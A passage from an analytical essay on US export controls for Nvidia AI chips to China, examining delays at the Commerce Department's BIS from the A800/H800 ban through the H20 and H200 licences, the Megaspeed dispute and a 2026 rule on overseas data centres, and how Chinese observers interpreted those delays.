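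Former officials told Allen that the government understood its mistake by December 2022, but it did not ban the A800 and H800 until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the year to 31 October 2023 exceeded $9 billion. That total includes chips that few people use for AI, and no precise sales figures for the two banned chips are public. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on H800s.

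The officials' date of December 2022 is fairly credible because it embarrasses their own government, though some of them may have been blaming colleagues. Procedure explains part of the ten-month delay that followed. BIS drafts a rule and negotiates it with other departments, chiefly State, Defense and Energy. If the rule is significant, a White House office reviews it and collects objections from the rest of the government, which can take up to 90 days. BIS then sends the rule to the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for publication. Congress has exempted export controls from the usual duty to invite public comments first, so BIS can put an *interim final rule* into force immediately and take comments afterwards.

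These steps can be quick. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced a rule on a newer chip, the H200, 36 days after President Trump said he would allow its sale. But that rule relaxed the controls, while the 2023 revision had to set limits that Nvidia could not get around a second time. Officials who had just overlooked the fuses had good reason to be careful.

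The administration may also have waited for diplomatic reasons. After the balloon incident of early 2023, it spent months trying to restore contact with Beijing, and the secretary of state and the commerce secretary both visited China that summer. Allen did not mention this motive in his testimony, and without the internal files nobody can say how much of the ten months was due to drafting and how much to diplomacy.

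Chinese companies could take advantage of a delay without knowing its cause, since they mainly needed to guess how long it would last. As Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported, Allen told the committee that the government had "telegraphed" limits on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, in July 2024 and imposed them only in December. Huawei used the time to build a "multi-year stockpile". In his written testimony, he described two other Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, which bought American chipmaking equipment because they expected further controls. They never used some of it, and later sold equipment to SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker.

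### The H20 licences

After the 2023 revision, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration banned it in April 2025 and changed its mind three months later.

| 2025 | Events |
| --- | --- |
| 14 July | Nvidia says the government has assured it that it will get licences for the H20. |
| Late July | The government begins reviewing the applications. |
| 31 July | China's internet regulator summons Nvidia over the chip's security. |
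| 1 August | Reuters reports that BIS has issued no H20 licences. |
| 6 August | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, meets Trump at the White House. |
| 8 August | The Commerce Department begins issuing licences. |
| 27 August | Nvidia says some customers have licences but it has shipped nothing under them. |

In July, *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* (Kurtenbach, 2025) reported that Nvidia had won approval, when it had only been assured that approval would follow. Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) reported the late start of the review, and SCMP's *US starts issuing licences to Nvidia to export H20 chips to China* reported the first licences.

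The Reuters story, which Maritime Professional reprinted as *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), blamed the delays on turmoil that had left BIS "nearly paralyzed". Thousands of applications were waiting, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Experienced staff had resigned, and BIS had not filled important vacancies. Jeffrey Kessler, who had run the bureau since March, had told staff to limit their contact with companies, and some staff accused him of micromanaging.

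A Bloomberg investigation from the spring of 2026, reprinted by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, found that managers told licensing officers to suspend all processing soon after Trump took office, and that the pause lasted for months. Kessler then insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, although BIS handles more than a hundred a day. The bureau had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19 per cent of its staff. Ten of the twelve most senior posts in the licensing unit had changed hands since the start of 2025.

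In the first half of 2025, chip companies waited 76 days on average for licences to export to allies such as Canada and Japan. The average for all applications in the 2023 fiscal year was 38 days. The two figures cover different goods, so they can't show exactly how much BIS had slowed down.

Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that BIS had processed about 25 per cent fewer licences in 2025. Somebody familiar with the bureau's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and blamed the drop partly on a 15 per cent fall in applications and a 43-day government shutdown. Those two factors could account for the whole drop. If BIS processed nothing during the shutdown, it lost 12 per cent of the year, and taking 12 per cent off a workload already down by 15 per cent gives a fall of about 25 per cent. But the shutdown began in October, so it can't explain the long waits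 in the first half of the year or the backlog in August, and fewer applications should have shortened the queue.

### Disorder and bargaining

Nvidia waited 25 days from the assurance to the first licences, less than the 2023 average of 38 days. If each application has the same chance of being answered every day, as in the earlier arithmetic, about half of ordinary applications would have taken longer than 25 days even in that better year. The wait seemed long because the government had already announced the answer.

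Heise's *USA grants first licenses for export of Nvidia GPUs to China*, citing the Financial Times, says that Huang had waited in vain for the government to carry out the July agreement and then went back to see Trump. Press reports cited by DW say that at this meeting he agreed to give the government a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue, which was set at 15 per cent. The first licences came two days later. With an average wait of 38 days, the chance of a first licence arriving in any given two days is about 5 per cent, so the meeting very probably affected the timing.

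The White House may have held the licences back until Nvidia agreed to pay. In that case the delay would have been strategic, but aimed at an American company rather than China. Or the applications may simply have been stuck, with Trump asking for money when Huang came to complain. The rest of the backlog favours this second account, at least for how the delay began. One trade consultant told Reuters that licences were also slow for sensors, radars and sonar bound for Latin America and elsewhere, and there is no sign that the White House wanted a share of those sales. But Nvidia's application was not an ordinary one, since most exporters can't get a meeting with the president.

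The bargain also seems to have caused a delay, because the two sides made it before anybody had worked out how to carry it out. Fortune (2025) reported that at the end of August Nvidia's finance chief said officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 per cent but had published no regulation to require it. Nvidia had licences by then, but no settled legal terms for the payment. Chinese buyers may also have hesitated after their own regulator questioned the chip's security.

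### How it looked from China

Chinese commentators saw strategy in the H20 approval rather than in the wait. In *Beware of the US "chip card"*, published in the state newspaper China Daily on 18 July, Meng, Xu-Pan and Wang (2025) warned readers not to mistake the approval for a change of policy. They cited the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had called the controls a "negotiating chip" in trade talks. China Daily's *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025), published on 4 August, argued that Washington had let the H20 back in to hold off Huawei's Ascend chips.

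American officials had said much the same. China Daily quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the H20: "The fourth one down, we want to keep China using it." It also quoted David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who wanted to deny Huawei a huge home market from which to compete abroad. The newspaper presented these remarks as a single plan, though three officials who gave overlapping reasons may each have supported the decision for reasons of their own. Still, the newspaper was not over-attributing when it saw the policy as intentional, because the officials behind it had said publicly what they intended.

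The August article came out three days after Reuters had reported that no licences existed, yet it referred to the "green light" for shipments as if Washington had already given it. China Daily could have used the missing licences as evidence of American bad faith, but did not. Chinese-speaking readers outside the mainland and English-speaking readers in Hong Kong could easily find the ordinary explanation. *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, repeated the account of a paralysed bureau.

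The regulator's complaint may be a better example of Jervis's perception of centralization. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the Cyberspace Administration of China noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. A few members of Congress don't decide what Nvidia builds, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. But the regulator may have understood this and wanted a reason to discourage Chinese companies from buying the H20.

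Foreign journalists then made a similar mistake about China. Many reported that the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, had attacked Nvidia in a commentary. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, points out that the piece never appeared in the newspaper. One of the paper's commentary editors had posted it on the social media app WeChat. It was written in a chatty style and lacked the formal byline that marks the leadership's agreed view. The post was still official in some sense, and was probably meant to make Nvidia uncomfortable, but it carried much less authority than the headlines suggested.

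The most consequential misreading, if it was one, may have involved another rule, which extended BIS's restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. By August 2025 BIS had spent months on a draft. It issued the rule that autumn, and within days China responded with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, and cited the rule as part of its justification. The draft had been stuck for months in a disorganised agency and could have come out at almost any time, but anyone in Beijing who assumed that Washington had picked the date would have seen a deliberate blow during trade talks. However, China had reason to object to the rule whenever it came, and may have prepared its own limits beforehand. The two governments agreed to a truce in October that suspended the American rule.

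The evidence that China misread American delays is thin. It consists of newspaper articles and official statements written to persuade, and Chinese officials' internal assessments are not public. The evidence for 2022–23 is even thinner. An analyst in Beijing could have reasoned then that Washington had banned the best chips but tolerated slightly worse ones for a year, so it must want China to stay dependent on Nvidia. If Allen's sources are right, that theory was wrong in 2023, because American officials had meant to push China back to a chip from 2017, but by July 2025 it fairly described what Lutnick said he wanted.

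### The record in 2026

The H200 decision followed the same pattern as the H20 decision. Trump announced it on 8 December 2025, with the government to receive 25 per cent of the revenue, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House foreign affairs committee, complained that the administration had used export controls "as a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China", as reported in The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Meeks had partisan reasons to say so, but China Daily read the policy the same way, and its reading is hard to attribute to distance or ignorance when a senior American legislator shared it.

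In November 2026 American officials disagreed in public about a delay of their own. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, faces accusations of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that White House and intelligence officials had pressed the Commerce Department since the autumn of 2025 to add Megaspeed to the *entity list* of companies that American exporters need a licence to supply. Their sources said Lutnick had resisted because he feared escalating the trade war. When Bessent asked about it in a meeting, Lutnick reportedly said he didn't know why the company wasn't listed and would look into it.

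Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the trade representative had all favoured listing Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026). Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The Commerce and Justice departments instead described an investigation, led by Justice, that had been under way since 2024.

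The investigation doesn't explain much of the delay. American agents had already visited Megaspeed in June 2025, so prosecutors had less reason to worry that blacklisting the company would alert it. Trump's explanation is more plausible, and it makes the delay strategic, though the purpose was to keep relations with China calm. A Chinese observer who took the inaction as a sign of American goodwill would have been roughly right about Lutnick but wrong about four other parts of the government.

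On 16 November BIS released an interim final rule on overseas data centres. BIS (2026) announced, unusually, that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent had evidently got hold of the pen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use their chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The limit equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
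- Advanced chips need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned customers.
- BIS formally repealed most of a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports, 18 months after saying that it would not enforce it.

Chinese companies soon expected the rule to delay their models. The Chinese government objected the next day. The commerce ministry said the measures departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of economic coercion in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Both ministries treated the United States as a single actor, which is normal in diplomacy and reveals little about what their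 officials believed.

Domestic politics explains the timing at least as well as strategy toward China does. Bessent's quarrel with Lutnick had become public only days earlier, and Congress was pressing for tougher controls. The date looked suspicious because Trump left that day for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi, and he could have wanted to arrive with a new threat.

The waits in these cases varied a great deal:

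| Decision | Start of the wait | Action | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban the A800 and H800 | Officials see the flaw, December 2022 | October 2023 | About 10 months |
| Restrict high-bandwidth memory | First signals, July 2024 | December 2024 | About 5 months |
| License the H20 | Assurance to Nvidia, 14 July 2025 | 8 August 2025 | 25 days |
| Allow H200 applications | Trump's announcement, 8 December 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 36 days |
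| List Megaspeed | Officials begin to press, autumn 2025 | None by 13 November 2026 | About a year |

Permission to sell came within weeks, while restrictions took months, but the two waits are measured from different points. The wait for the two permissions starts when the government has announced its decision, and the wait for the restrictions starts when somebody inside notices a problem or proposes a remedy. An outsider might conclude from the gap that Washington stalls when a decision would hurt Nvidia or upset China, since a merely disorganised agency should be slow at both. That may be partly true, but these cases are weak evidence for it, also because five well-known cases are not a representative sample of what BIS does.

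The new rule will soon produce another delay that is hard to interpret. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a licence. If BIS takes 76 days on average, as it did for chip exports to allies in early 2025, about 31 per cent of applicants would still be waiting at the deadline even if they all applied on the first day. Their Chinese customers could lose access because of an ordinary backlog that would look the same as a refusal to observers in Beijing.
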